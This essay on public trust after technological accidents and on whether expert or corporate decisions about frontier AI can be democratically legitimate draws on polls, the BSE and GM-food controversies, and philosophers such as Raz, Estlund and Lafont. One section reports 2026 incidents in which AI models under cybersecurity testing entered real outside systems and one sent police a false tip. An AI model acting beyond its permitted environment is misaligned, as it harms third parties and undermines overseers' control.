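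In Japan, the share of people who wanted to reduce the use of nuclear power rose from 44% a few weeks after the accident to 70% a year later (Pew Research Center, 2012). By then, 80% disapproved of how the government had handled the crisis, and 88% disapproved of the plant's operator, TEPCO. The public had learned over that year how the two had performed, so the later rise suggests that people were reacting to more than the accident itself.

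The newspaper Asahi has polled people since 2013 on whether Japan should restart its idle reactors. Support was 28% that year and first reached a majority in February 2023, when 51% were in favour and 42% against. World Nuclear News' *Poll finds record support for Japanese reactor restarts* attributes this partly to higher energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine. Support was again 51% in February 2026, according to The Star's *Embracing a nuclear-powered future* (2026). A different poll, reported in Jiji Press' *Over 40 Pct Back Restart of Nuclear Plants* (2025), found 45% in favour, 26% against and 29% without an opinion. People may have accepted the reactors because they want cheaper electricity, and still not have forgiven the people who run them.

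### Mad cows and modified crops

The British government played down the risk that mad cow disease posed to people, and the risk turned out to be real. Vets identified the disease, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), in British cattle in 1986. Ministers told the public for years that beef was safe, and in 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that the disease had probably passed to humans. The human form killed 178 people in Britain.

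A public inquiry into BSE, or mad cow disease, led by Lord Phillips, concluded in 2000 that the British government had not lied about the risk to humans, because it had believed the risk was remote. But ministers were so anxious to prevent panic that they gave more reassurance than the evidence justified. According to the inquiry, people felt betrayed when they learned that BSE had probably spread to humans, and they lost confidence in official statements about other risks too.

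British supermarkets began selling a clearly labelled genetically modified (GM) tomato purée in February 1996, and it sold well. Later that year, American GM soya arrived mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers couldn't tell which products contained it. Support for GM food fell in most EU countries between 1996 and 1999. The supermarkets dropped the purée in 1999, and the EU approved no new GM crops from late 1998 until 2004.

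Many people have blamed the mad cow crisis for the rejection of GM food. GM food had not caused a comparable disaster, but the officials vouching for it had also vouched for beef. Americans, who had not been through the crisis, accepted GM crops with much less resistance.

Austria is a problem for this explanation. In April 1997, about 1.2 million of its 8 million people signed a petition against genetic engineering, although the country had found no BSE in its own cattle. Austrians had read about the British scandal, but they also had other reasons to object, including a large organic farming sector. Shoppers throughout Europe saw little benefit to themselves in a crop that mainly made farmers' work easier. The BSE crisis probably made official reassurance less convincing, especially in Britain, but Europeans might well have rejected genetically modified crops without it.

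Poortinga and Pidgeon's British survey suggests that, instead of reassurance, people wanted labels on GM food, public consultation, a test that could detect GM produce, and company liability for damage. These were the most important conditions for keeping their trust in the regulation of GM crops. With labels and a test, shoppers could avoid GM food without deciding whether to believe officials.

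### Confidence in scientists after COVID-19

During the pandemic, experts and officials sometimes presented uncertain advice as certain. Early in 2020, American health officials told the public that masks would not protect them, then reversed that advice in April. In the spring of 2021, the head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention said that vaccinated people do not carry the virus. By that summer, many vaccinated people were catching the virus and passing it on.

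Americans' confidence in scientists held steady when the advice on masks changed, then fell later. In Pew's surveys, 86% had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists in January 2019, 87% in late April 2020 and 84% that November. The figure fell to 78% by December 2021 and 73% by October 2023, then recovered to 76% a year later. The fall was much larger among Republicans. The share of them with little or no confidence in scientists rose from 14% in April 2020 to 38% in October 2023. Supporters of both parties had heard the same mistaken claims, so overconfident advice can't be the whole explanation. Party leaders had also taken very different positions on the experts who gave that advice.

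The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2024) found that Americans' confidence in scientists fell further after the worst of the pandemic. Between February 2023 and the following winter, the share who called scientists trustworthy fell from 67% to 59%, and the share who called them competent from 77% to 70%. Attacks on COVID-19 science and disputes about climate change both continued during that year, and the center did not ask people why they had changed their minds.

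Admitting uncertainty might have prevented some of this loss, but it can also make a source seem less competent. ISHN's *Good guys are more likely to cut ethical corners* (2011), a column in a workplace safety magazine, describes a 1995 study by Branden Johnson and Slovic in which people who read a risk assessment that acknowledged uncertainty thought its source more trustworthy but less competent. The columnist was sure that exaggerating the benefits of flu vaccines had made people distrust health officials, but conceded he had no quantitative study to prove it.

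That trade might be worth making for AI scientists, because Americans doubt their trustworthiness more than their competence. In an Annenberg centre survey, 36% of respondents had a lot or a great deal of trust in scientists to act in the interest of "people like you", compared with 12% for AI scientists.

### The AI incidents of 2026

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

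On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by government agencies. In July, one model had sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about unsolved murders. The police site marked the tip as spam, so it did little harm. But Fortune (2026), in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, reported that the city was angry at the company for taking two months to detect and report the problem, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

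There is little sign that these events changed Americans' expectations of AI. In September, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected the reverse. These figures had hardly changed since March, though the September poll followed several of the disclosures.

The comparison could easily have missed a change. Quinnipiac published the September results nine days before Anthropic disclosed the false tip, so they don't measure the reaction to the delay. Opinion may also have dipped in August and recovered, as it did within five months of Three Mile Island. And if each poll had about 1,400 respondents, a real shift of three or four points could have been indistinguishable from sampling error.

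The question was not a very sensitive test either. A break-in at a company's computer system doesn't affect most people's daily lives, and someone could lose all confidence in AI companies' testing and still expect a chatbot to help with a tax return. Quinnipiac's question about trust in the companies' leaders would be more useful, but it has no earlier result for comparison.

Other repeated questions are of limited help. YouGov asked in June and July whether AI was advancing too quickly, but both surveys came before the first disclosure. The UMass Poll found in September that disapproval of Trump's handling of AI had risen since March. That rise could reflect the incidents, the export controls on Anthropic's models, the Pentagon dispute or his general popularity.

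Many Americans were already worried about AI escaping control. In September, 73% told Quinnipiac they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Most respondents in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published the same month, worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. For them, news of a model breaking into a real system would have confirmed an existing fear, so a poll couldn't record much change in their views. But when Quinnipiac asked which worried respondents more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

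### Harm, concealment or denial

People might withdraw their trust after an accident because of the harm it caused, because someone concealed it or was slow to report it, or because the people in charge had denied that it could happen. Real accidents usually combine all three, which makes their effects hard to separate.

Harm matters, since opposition to nuclear power after Chernobyl rose most where there was most fallout. But it can't be the only cause, because supporters of nuclear power lost almost all of their lead within weeks of the Three Mile Island accident, which injured nobody as far as anyone could tell. People may have been reacting to the harm that nearly happened or to the operator's conduct.

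The best evidence on concealment comes from another of Eiser and White's experiments. They described eight events at a nuclear plant to 64 people. In each event, the managers judged a situation to be dangerous or safe, were right or wrong, and told the public or kept quiet. The average effect on trust was slightly positive (0.22) when managers told the public and clearly negative (−0.80) when they kept quiet.

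By contrast, whether managers had been right made no significant difference to trust overall. Trust rose more when they shut down the plant and warned residents because of an alarm that turned out to be faulty than when they openly reported a real danger. Trust was severely damaged only when managers missed a danger and kept quiet about it. Missing a danger and admitting it damaged trust much less, even though the example was a toxic leak that managers had caused by ignoring signs of corrosion.

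These results favour openness, but they came from a small, preliminary study. Participants read about each event once. They might forgive one false alarm and be much less patient with the fifth, and the same could be true of admitted failures. Participants also knew for certain which managers had been open because the researchers told them, whereas a real company that admits one incident can't easily prove that it isn't hiding another.

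There is weaker evidence that denying a risk beforehand worsens the public's reaction to an accident. The mad cow crisis is the clearest example, and the Phillips inquiry blamed the government's reassurances for the public's sense of betrayal. But people had also learned that they might have eaten something deadly, which would have angered them whatever ministers had said beforehand. An experiment could separate the two effects by describing the same accident to all participants and telling only half of them that the company had previously called it impossible.

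Unusually, several leaders of AI companies have warned publicly that their technology could be catastrophic, so the companies can hardly be accused of denying the risk in general. They can still be wrong about particular risks, for example if they assure the public that a test environment is sealed and a model gets out of it. People may also find it harder to forgive a company that warned of a danger and went ahead anyway, but none of these studies tested that.

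Prompt disclosure probably preserves some of the trust that would otherwise be lost after an incident, though nobody has yet shown this for AI. But a company can't disclose an incident until it notices it. Part of the two-month delay before Philadelphia's police learned of the false tip was the time Anthropic took to discover it. That part of the delay suggests poor monitoring rather than concealment, so a promise to be more open would not fix it.

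In a later experiment, Eiser and White found that when a doctor wrongly judged a situation to be safe, people trusted that doctor much less and doctors in general somewhat less. If people think about AI companies in the same way, a company that reports its failures promptly could still lose trust because of a competitor that hides them.

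## When deference to experts is compatible with democracy

A company that reported every failure promptly might win back the public's trust, but that would not give it the right to decide how much danger the public should face. Perceived legitimacy can exist without normative legitimacy, and vice versa. A general who seizes power may be popular without having any right to rule, and a court may have the right to hear a case even though most people think its judges are corrupt.

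The sociologist Max Weber defined legitimacy only by what people believe. He thought people accept their rulers out of tradition, faith in a leader or trust in the law, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010). For the political theorist David Beetham, legitimacy depends on whether people could justify a regime's power by their own standards, so a poll would have to cover those standards as well as the regime. Suppose most Americans think that only someone answerable to voters should set the safety threshold for a dangerous technology. AI developers mostly set their own thresholds, so they would fail the public's standard even if a poll found that the public trusted them.

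A public can also have bad standards, so a poll cannot settle whether a body has the right to decide. If most people in a country believed that only men should hold office, it would still be wrong to exclude women.

### The argument from expertise

The case for letting experts rule goes back at least to Plato. Applied to frontier AI, it runs like this:

1. Some decisions about frontier AI are better than others.
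2. Making the better ones takes knowledge that few people have.
3. Mistakes could be very costly, and some would be permanent.
4. When mistakes are costly, people should leave the decision to whoever is most likely to get it right.
5. So those who know most about frontier AI should make the decisions about it.

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) rejects the conclusion but admits its appeal. In a medical emergency, he asks, "what could be stupider than holding a vote?"

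Anyone who criticises a government's AI policy accepts that some decisions are better than others. It is less certain that anyone has the knowledge that the argument for deferring to experts requires. In *Political Authority and Expertise*, Peter argues that sufficiently robust expertise is often unavailable for complex political decisions. AI researchers disagree widely about extinction risk, which suggests that this is true of some decisions about AI. Still, someone who has tested a model usually knows more about it than someone who hasn't. It is harder to say whether this knowledge entitles the tester to decide.

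The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known argument that expertise sometimes justifies authority. His theory, which he revisited in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), treats authority as a service to the people under it. A person normally has authority over others if they will act better on the reasons they already have by following her orders than by deciding for themselves what to do. For example, a ship's captain entering an unfamiliar harbour already has a reason to avoid the rocks. If he is more likely to avoid them by obeying the harbour pilot than by using his own judgment, he should obey the pilot.

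Raz thought that such orders should replace a person's own reasoning on the matter, not just count as one more consideration. Suppose the pilot is right 95% of the time and the captain 70%. If the captain follows his own judgment whenever they disagree, he will be right 70% of the time, the same as he would be without the pilot.

*The Service Conception* (Kirby 2017) describes two further conditions in Raz's theory that limit experts' power. First, the authority must base its orders on an honest attempt to weigh the reasons that apply to the people it commands. An AI company that set its safety threshold by asking what would help it overtake a rival would fail this condition, however much its engineers knew. Second, it must matter more that people get the decision right than that they make it themselves. Choosing a husband usually fails this condition, since few women would let a matchmaker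 do it for them, even one with an excellent record.

### Finding the right expert

Raz added that people must be able to know who has authority over them. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, explains why this is demanding. An expert's orders are supposed to make up for other people's poor judgement, but they can't if people need equally good judgement to identify the expert.

In an invented example, a woman judging alone is right about AI risks 60% of the time. One adviser is right 90% of the time, and another, whom a company pays to reassure people, is right 20% of the time. If she can't tell them apart and picks one at random, she will be right 55% of the time ((90 + 20) ÷ 2), so she would do better judging alone. Following an adviser helps only if she picks the good one more than 57% of the time (0.57 × 90 + 0.43 × 20 ≈ 60).

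On technical questions, the criteria that Goldman and Anderson propose for judging experts may get her past that threshold. Viehoff is much more pessimistic about moral questions. A customer who can't make shoes can judge a shoemaker by whether the shoes fit, but he has only his own moral views to judge somebody's moral record by. People who disagree about how much risk is tolerable will therefore pick different experts, and a government needs authority over nearly all of those people at once.

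Viehoff also distinguishes the claim that people must obey someone because she is an expert from the claim that an office people must obey anyway should go to an expert. An airline has to ground a plane when the safety inspector orders it, because the law gives inspectors that power, and it makes sense to hire inspectors who understand aircraft. If the agency hired the wrong engineer by mistake, the airline would still have to obey her rather than the better engineer the agency turned down.

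Viehoff rejects the claim that political authority can be based on expertise itself, and thinks that rejecting it also undermines the strongest argument for giving experts a right to office. But voters and the people who design institutions may still look for expertise when they fill posts, so a country can staff an AI regulator with specialists without accepting that specialists have a right to rule.

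### What makes the expert the boss

Estlund's simpler objection to the argument from expertise is that someone's knowledge does not by itself give her authority over others. He calls inferring one from the other the "expert/boss fallacy": "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon knows better than her patient how to remove a tumour, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. The people whom a frontier model might harm were not asked for their consent.

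Most people never consented to their government either, so Estlund needs another basis for authority. He proposes that a justification for power must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. Crazy or vicious views, such as the belief that one race should rule the others, don't qualify, but many merely mistaken ones do. Even if the pope could communicate directly with God, he argues, that would not entitle governments to force atheists to obey Catholic doctrine. Similarly, a person can reasonably doubt that an AI company's researchers know best when to release a model. If so, the researchers can't base their authority over her on their expertise, even if she is wrong.

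It isn't obvious which views count as qualified, because Estlund leaves the list of disqualifying features open. Someone who opposes all advanced AI on religious grounds probably holds a qualified view, and someone who would welcome human extinction probably doesn't. Viehoff notes that critics doubt there is any principled way to complete the list.

The economist Bryan Caplan made a different objection to Estlund's argument in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006). He found "because I know best" a much better answer to Estlund's question than "because there are more of us". A majority that bans an AI model bosses its users about, just as a panel of experts would. Estlund accepted in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that majorities boss people about, and said that some bosses can be legitimate.

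Estlund bases his case for democracy on what people expect of a decision procedure, rather than on numbers. He thinks they expect it to be fair and also better than chance at finding good answers. Tossing a coin would give everyone an equal chance of changing the result, but hardly anyone would accept a law made that way. His model is the jury. A prison guard should not free a convict because he privately thinks the jury got it wrong, but the verdict would not bind him in this way if juries ignored the evidence.

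A democratic decision can therefore bind people even when it is mistaken. Estlund's example is a taxpayer whose democratically set tax is higher than justice allows, though not ruinous. Raz's theory has trouble with such cases, since the taxpayer might act more justly by following a wise economist instead. Scott Hershovitz (*Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*) and Rondel (*Raz on Authority and Democracy*, 2012) argue that Raz's account fails to explain the authority of democratic government.

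Estlund's view gives little support to politicians who ignore experts. If a parliament passed an AI law without hearing from anyone who had tested a frontier model, it would be acting like a jury that reached a verdict without considering the evidence.

### A 1% chance of serious harm

Suppose all the experts agree that a new model has a 1% chance of causing serious harm if its developer releases it. They could still disagree about whether to release it.

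In a simple version of the decision, the developer can make two mistakes: releasing a model that turns out to be harmful, or holding back one that would have been safe. Holding back a safe model also has a cost, such as a medical discovery that comes a year later. Releasing is the better choice if

1% × cost of the harm < 99% × cost of holding back a safe model

Suppose two experts agree that a model has a 1% chance of causing harm if released. One thinks the harm would be 50 times as bad as needlessly holding back the model. She would release it, because 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, which is less than 0.99, the chance that holding it back would be needless. Her colleague thinks the harm would be 200 times as bad. He would not release it, because 0.01 × 200 = 2, which is more than 0.99. The break-even ratio is 99. Neither expert has made a mistake about the model, and no test of it would show which ratio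 is right.

Facts can sometimes make the disagreement irrelevant. If better safeguards cut the risk to 0.4%, the colleague's figure would fall to 0.8, below the 0.996 on the other side, and both would release the model. But they might also disagree about matters that the formula leaves out. For example, the benefits might go mostly to paying customers, while the harm would fall on hospital patients who had never heard of the model. A rule that allows every release with a 1% risk is also much more dangerous than any single release. If 20 such releases have independent risks, the chance that at least one causes serious harm is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

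The division between experts supplying the 1% and elected politicians deciding what to do about it is not entirely clean. The philosopher Heather Douglas explains why in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Scientists have to decide how much evidence they need before reporting a finding, and the right amount depends partly on how bad it would be to be wrong. Douglas discusses studies of rats that had eaten dioxin, an industrial pollutant, in which pathologists counted different numbers of tumours on the same liver slides. Their judgments on borderline slides could lead to needless regulation if they counted too many tumours, or endanger people's health if they counted too few.

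AI evaluators also get borderline results. Suppose they ask a model 1,000 times to help with a cyberattack, and it clearly helps 10 times and arguably helps another 20. They can report a rate of 1% or 3%. An evaluator who worries more about missing a danger than about raising a false alarm has a reason to prefer 3%.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave an older reply to this kind of argument, which is that scientists should report probabilities and let other people act on them. The evaluators could publish both figures. That works well for one choice, but a study that involves ten yes-or-no choices has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible versions, too many for politicians to read. Evaluators can't remove every value judgement from the work, but they can publish the few choices that change the result most and say which way they leaned.

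Politicians can also blur the line between ends and means by setting vague goals. Leruth and Tortola (2025), in *The politics of expertise in the covid-19 pandemic*, start from the principle that politics should set the ends of policy and experts the means, but point out that whoever carries out a vague goal also helps define it. If a law requires a regulator to keep AI risks "acceptably low", the regulator has to decide what is acceptable. If the law instead sets a maximum probability for a defined kind of disaster, the regulator is left with a technical question, though a very hard one.

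Experts have a much stronger claim to obedience once someone else has settled the goal. Viehoff imagines a passenger having a heart attack on a plane. A doctor on board can't treat him but can tell another passenger what to do, and that passenger should obey because she already has a duty to help save his life. Similarly, if a legislature has decided what risk is acceptable, a developer might have a duty to follow an expert tester's instructions on how to measure the risk.

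### Blind deference

The philosopher Cristina Lafont rejects political arrangements that expect citizens to defer blindly to experts, majorities or anyone else. Lafont (2020), *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, explains that people defer blindly when they have no reason to expect the decisions to match those they would make themselves if they thought the matter through with the relevant information. People who know little about a subject can therefore defer to others without doing so blindly.

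A man who knows nothing about AI testing but follows the advice of a consumer group whose aims he shares isn't deferring blindly. He would be if he chose between candidates by tossing a coin. He might also defer blindly to an excellent scientist if he picked her only because she is likely to be right, without knowing whether she shared his values. In Lafont's view, a correct decision might still conflict with his interests and aims.

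This matters to Lafont because laws force people to do things. Scientists can ignore a view they have long disproved, but lawmakers owe an answer even to people they think are wrong, because those people have an equal right to shape the laws they must obey. Lafont doesn't require everyone to agree. In *A militant defence of democracy* (2020), she accepts that a mistaken decision can be legitimate, as long as citizens have an effective legal right to contest it.

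One reply is that representative government already depends on delegation. Voters choose politicians, who appoint ministers, who rely on officials and scientists. Few voters know what any of these people will decide about AI. *The Possibility of Democratic Participation*, a review of Lafont's book, raises the related problem that the division of labour leaves citizens ignorant of much of politics.

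Lafont accepts delegation, because a voter who elects someone with similar aims has a reason to expect decisions she could accept. Lafont disagrees with another political theorist, Jane Mansbridge, who seems to think that deference isn't blind if citizens authorise the decision-maker and can withdraw that authority later. Lafont answers that people who handed all decisions to a dictator would not be living in a democracy, even if they could later change their minds.

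She is right that a right to revoke power isn't enough, but her own test may be too weak. It counts deference as non-blind if there is even a weak reason to expect agreement, and long chains of delegation make the reasons very weak. Suppose a voter elects a legislator, who sets up an AI agency, which approves a standards body, which hires a testing firm. Suppose also that each of these four has an 80% chance of acting as the one before would have wished. The chance that the voter's wishes are carried through all four steps is then 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The 80% figure is invented and crude, but the calculation suggests that elections alone give voters little influence over how a firm tests an AI model. Voters also need ways to object further down the chain.

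Politicians can defer blindly too. *The expertocratic shortcut*, a response to Lafont, argues that she overlooks scientific experts who expect politicians to accept their agenda without question. A minister who approves whatever AI specialists propose isn't using her power to decide.

### Ways of combining expertise and democracy

Few people want a government made up entirely of experts, and a modern government without any would be hopeless. Moore (2020), in *Three Models of Democratic Expertise*, therefore asks who should question the experts, and compares three answers:

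| Model | Who questions the experts | What it asks of citizens | A weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | Elected politicians | Vote, and report problems | Politicians may know too little to ask good questions |
| Participatory | Ordinary citizens, for example in a mini-public | Study the evidence, if chosen | Everyone else has to rely on a small group |
| Associative | Campaigns and other groups with their own experts | Support a group that shares their interests | Groups are partial and may drown each other out |

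Voters have the least to do under the representative model. Moore quotes the philosopher John Dewey's remark that the person wearing a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. Someone who lost her job to an AI system can tell her representative about it without knowing how the system works. Her representative then has to question the specialists. Max Weber wanted parliaments to have strong research resources of their own for this purpose. Without them, a legislator who wants to challenge an AI company may have to rely on the company's own information.

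Experts who side with campaigners can change what counts as knowledge. When experts at the British agriculture ministry studied the effects of Chernobyl fallout on sheep, they failed to recognise what farmers in Cumbria knew. AIDS activists did better than the farmers. They learned enough science to challenge how researchers ran clinical trials, and they could threaten to stop cooperating. Most people affected by AI can't make such a threat, because a developer can usually do without any one of them.

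Moore doesn't think a country has to pick one model, but he warns that the models can work against each other. Groups that challenge official experts can expose hidden value judgements, but they can also undermine a vaccination policy that voters have approved, or make a solid scientific consensus look shaky. Experts know this and sometimes hide their doubts in public, which makes the challenges more necessary.

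Transparency also has a drawback, because experts who know that laypeople are watching may do what looks right to laypeople instead of what works best. For example, an AI evaluator might choose a dramatic test that everyone understands over a dull one from which she would learn more.

The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk wants experts to air their disagreements in public. In *Politics and Expertise* (2021), she argues that scientists' advice already reflects choices about what to study and how to treat uncertainty, so the public shouldn't take it as a neutral starting point. One of her proposals is a science court in which experts would argue opposing sides before a jury of citizens, who would consider both the facts and the policy question. In earlier versions of the idea, from the 1960s and 1970s, scientists would have acted as judges and ruled only on the facts.

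A hearing of this kind suits questions on which experts are divided, such as the chance of an AI catastrophe. But if 97 of 100 researchers agreed that a safeguard didn't work, one witness on each side would mislead the jury, and Goldman's warning about well-coached speakers would apply. Much of the evidence on frontier models is also secret, and knowledgeable witnesses for both sides would be hard to find if nearly everyone who has studied a model works for its developer. Moore notes that Pamuk has defended public funding of science partly because it helps the public scrutinise experts. For AI, that could mean paying university researchers to test frontier models independently.

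### Power exercised through AI

After releasing a model, a developer still decides which requests it will refuse and how it will describe a disputed election. The developer can also change these rules overnight for millions of users. The philosopher Seth Lazar, who has studied what would make such power legitimate, distinguishes what power is used for, how the powerful use it, and who holds it. Even if a company chose good rules and applied them consistently, people could still ask why a company should make them.

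In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), Lazar argues that reasonably competent members of a political community must be able to tell whether those with power over them have a right to it and use it legitimately. The powerful therefore owe explanations to the whole community, not only to the person a decision affects. If a bank's computer system turned down a loan, a private letter might show the applicant what to change next time, but it would not help other citizens judge whether the bank treated people like her fairly.

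Companies can answer that nobody has to use their products. Customers who dislike one chatbot's rules can switch to another, an option citizens don't have with laws. This is a good reply for adults who choose their own chatbot. It is weaker for an employee whose firm chose the chatbot, and useless for a patient whose hospital loses its records to a hacker using an AI assistant.

### Testing scientists, regulators and companies

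These arguments suggest four tests for anyone who asks the public to accept a decision about frontier AI:

- **Mandate:** Did someone with the right to do so give them this decision?
- **Accountability:** Can anyone question them, and punish or replace them if they decide badly?
- **Public reasons:** Do they explain the decision well enough for outsiders to check it?
- **Reversibility:** Can anyone undo the decision before it does permanent damage?

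Scientists rarely have a mandate to decide what risk other people should run. A government that asks them for advice gives them a mandate only to advise. They answer mostly to other scientists, who can expose a faked result but have no special standing to punish a value judgement that the public dislikes. But they usually publish their reasons, though METR's redacted report on Anthropic's research shows that AI evaluators can't always do so, and politicians can reject their advice. All this makes deference to scientists on questions of fact fairly easy to reconcile with democracy, but it doesn't justify leaving the release decision to them.

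Regulators can have the clearest mandate if a legislature gives them one, as the AI Act does for the European Commission. The American National Security Agency's role in classifying models comes from an executive order, which an elected president signed but Congress did not vote on. Courts and legislatures can hold both bodies to account.

American regulators do worst at giving public reasons for their decisions. One test is classified, a review framework was still secret in mid-October, and a letter to Anthropic went unexplained. Some secrecy is reasonable, but officials could show classified evidence to a judge or a legislative committee and publish a summary of the rest. Otherwise, the public cannot tell a sound decision from a personal grudge.

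Officials lifted the June restrictions on Anthropic's models after 18 days, which at least shows that a government can undo a ban. The delay may have hurt customers, but a government can reverse a decision to block a safe model and may not get the chance to reverse a decision to allow a dangerous one.

A narrow mandate makes independence from politicians easier to accept. Leruth and Tortola suggest the European Central Bank as an example, because it has one main task, keeping prices stable. Anyone can compare the latest inflation figures with its target. An AI regulator responsible for preventing catastrophes would be much harder to judge, because several years without one could mean that it was doing well, it was lucky, or there was never much danger. It would need goals that outsiders can check sooner, such as testing every new frontier model before release or investigating every serious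 incident within a month.

Companies have the weakest mandate. The law mostly allows them to release models, but that doesn't give them the authority to decide what risks strangers should bear. Managers answer to their owners first. Customers can leave and victims can sometimes sue, though a court can do little for the victims of a catastrophe. Some companies explain themselves at length, and Anthropic gave the public more reasons in the June dispute than the government did, but that improves its position on only one of the four tests.

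Whether a release can be reversed depends on how the company releases the model. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did in June, though someone may already have used it to steal data. If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can keep a copy, and nobody can recall them all. Outside the EU, the company that chose to release a model usually also decides whether to withdraw it, and it may be slow to admit a mistake.

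A company's decisions are easiest to defend when the people who bear the risk have agreed to it, as when volunteers try an early version of a writing assistant, and hardest when a mistake would be permanent and would mainly harm other people.

Procedures like these take time, and if a model starts breaking into hospital systems, the response can't wait for a parliamentary debate. A legislature can prepare for this by giving a regulator emergency powers. It could, for instance, let the regulator suspend a model for 14 days, require the regulator to publish its reasons within that time, and leave any extension to a court. The regulator would justify its decision only after acting, but it would be using a power that voters' representatives had granted and could take away.

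### People abroad who have no vote

Even a perfectly democratic American decision about frontier AI would leave out most of the people it affects. A hacker could use an American model to attack a hospital in Kenya, and Kenyans can't vote out the officials who let the developer release the model.

Philosophers disagree about who should have a say in such cases. According to the "all affected" principle, everyone a decision affects should take part in it. The "all subjected" principle gives a say only to the people who must obey the decision. The release affects the Kenyan patients, but American AI law doesn't bind them. Lafont thinks democracy can extend beyond the state without replacing the "all subjected" principle with the "all affected" principle.

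The "all affected" principle is attractive when the harm is this serious, but it is hard to apply. A widely used AI model affects nearly everyone a little, so nearly every major release would require a world vote. Knowing in advance whom a release will affect is also difficult. People who would gain from the model would have as good a claim to take part as people it might harm. For example, a Kenyan clinic that uses it to read X-rays might vote against Kenyans who fear a cyberattack.

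Restricting the vote to those who must obey also produces awkward results. The June restrictions denied Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States access to their own company's models. These employees must obey American laws but can't vote in national elections.

An international body could represent more of the people at risk. But its mandate would come from its member governments, including some unelected ones, and voters would be even further from its decisions than from a national regulator's.

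Some smaller steps don't require a world government. A national regulator could give harm to foreigners the same weight as harm to its own citizens when it decides whether a model is safe enough. It could also share test results with other governments and let foreign victims sue in its courts. Other countries can make their own rules, as the EU has done, but keeping a model off the local market doesn't stop someone elsewhere from using it in an attack. The patients in Kenya would still depend on the judgement of officials they had no part in choosing and couldn't remove.

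## Ways of giving the public a part in AI oversight

Even people who have a vote on frontier AI will often be on the losing side. Whether Congress bans a kind of model or allows it, millions of Americans will dislike the result. A law works much better if most of its opponents accept it anyway, and psychologists who study procedural fairness think people will accept an unwelcome decision if they believe the authorities reached it fairly.

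### Whether a fair procedure wins over the losers

Tyler, in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, divides procedural fairness into how authorities make decisions and how they treat people. Authorities decide fairly if they are neutral and give people a voice, a chance to make their case before the decision. They treat people fairly if they show respect and earn trust. A driver may resent a fine less if the police officer is polite and lets him explain himself first.

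Most early studies were about encounters like this one, with police officers, judges or managers. In 1994, Tyler's *Governing amid Diversity* tested whether fairness also matters in national lawmaking. He ran two telephone experiments with 502 people each in the San Francisco area. In the first, people imagined that Congress was considering federal aid for hospitals that perform abortions. Tyler varied what the congressional committee decided, whether its members represented all points of view or mostly one side, and whether its proceedings gave people a voice. The second was about job training for disadvantaged African Americans. He wanted to know whether a fair procedure would make people more willing to vote for politicians who had backed a policy they disliked.

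Tyler concluded that fair procedures make Congress more legitimate in people's eyes, and that people of different races, incomes and ideologies judge fairness by the same criteria. He also asked the second group about the real Congress, but those answers can't show whether seeing Congress as fair leads people to respect it, because people who already respect Congress may assume it acts fairly.

*Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) reports 27 experiments in Sweden that separated the effects of the procedure from those of the outcome. In 18 of them, people read about a decision, such as whether to ban religious symbols in local schools. In the other nine, the researchers gave school classes an average of about $290 each to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party. The researchers asked all participants beforehand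 which outcome they preferred.

Getting that outcome raised people's acceptance about twice as much as a better procedure did, even when the better procedure was a direct vote instead of a decision by experts or politicians. It rarely mattered whether experts or politicians decided. In another test, 1,001 Swedish adults read about a decision on banning begging in their municipality. The outcome strongly affected whether they accepted the decision, but acceptance was not significantly higher after a referendum than after a vote of the local council.

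Esaiasson and colleagues also explain why procedures can look more powerful than they are. People who thought a procedure fair were much more likely to accept the decision, but people who got their way were more likely to call the procedure fair in the first place. Take some invented effects on a scale from 0 to 1. A referendum raises people's sense of fairness by 0.2, and so does winning. Each full point of perceived fairness raises acceptance by 0.5, and winning adds another 0.1 directly. The total effects on acceptance are then

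referendum: 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10

winning: 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.20

A survey would find a strong link between perceived fairness and acceptance, yet a government that switched to a referendum would gain only 0.10.

The two sets of findings are compatible because Tyler asked what people thought of Congress and its members, while Esaiasson and colleagues asked whether people would accept a particular decision. Esaiasson's team accepts that fair procedures may build trust in authorities over the years. But a government that is about to ban or allow a dangerous model needs people to accept its decision now, and a fair procedure is unlikely to help much. It is likely to help even less with people who hold strong moral views. In some earlier research, such people cared little about how the authorities had reached a decision, so a well-run hearing is unlikely to reassure someone who thinks a new model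 could kill her children.

Listening to citizens makes them slightly more willing to accept a decision. In a survey experiment and a case study, Esaiasson found that politicians gained more acceptance by listening to citizens and explaining a decision than by following majority opinion. But people who didn't get the decision they wanted found it hard to believe that anyone had listened. An AI regulator that consults the public would therefore benefit from publishing what it changed as a result.

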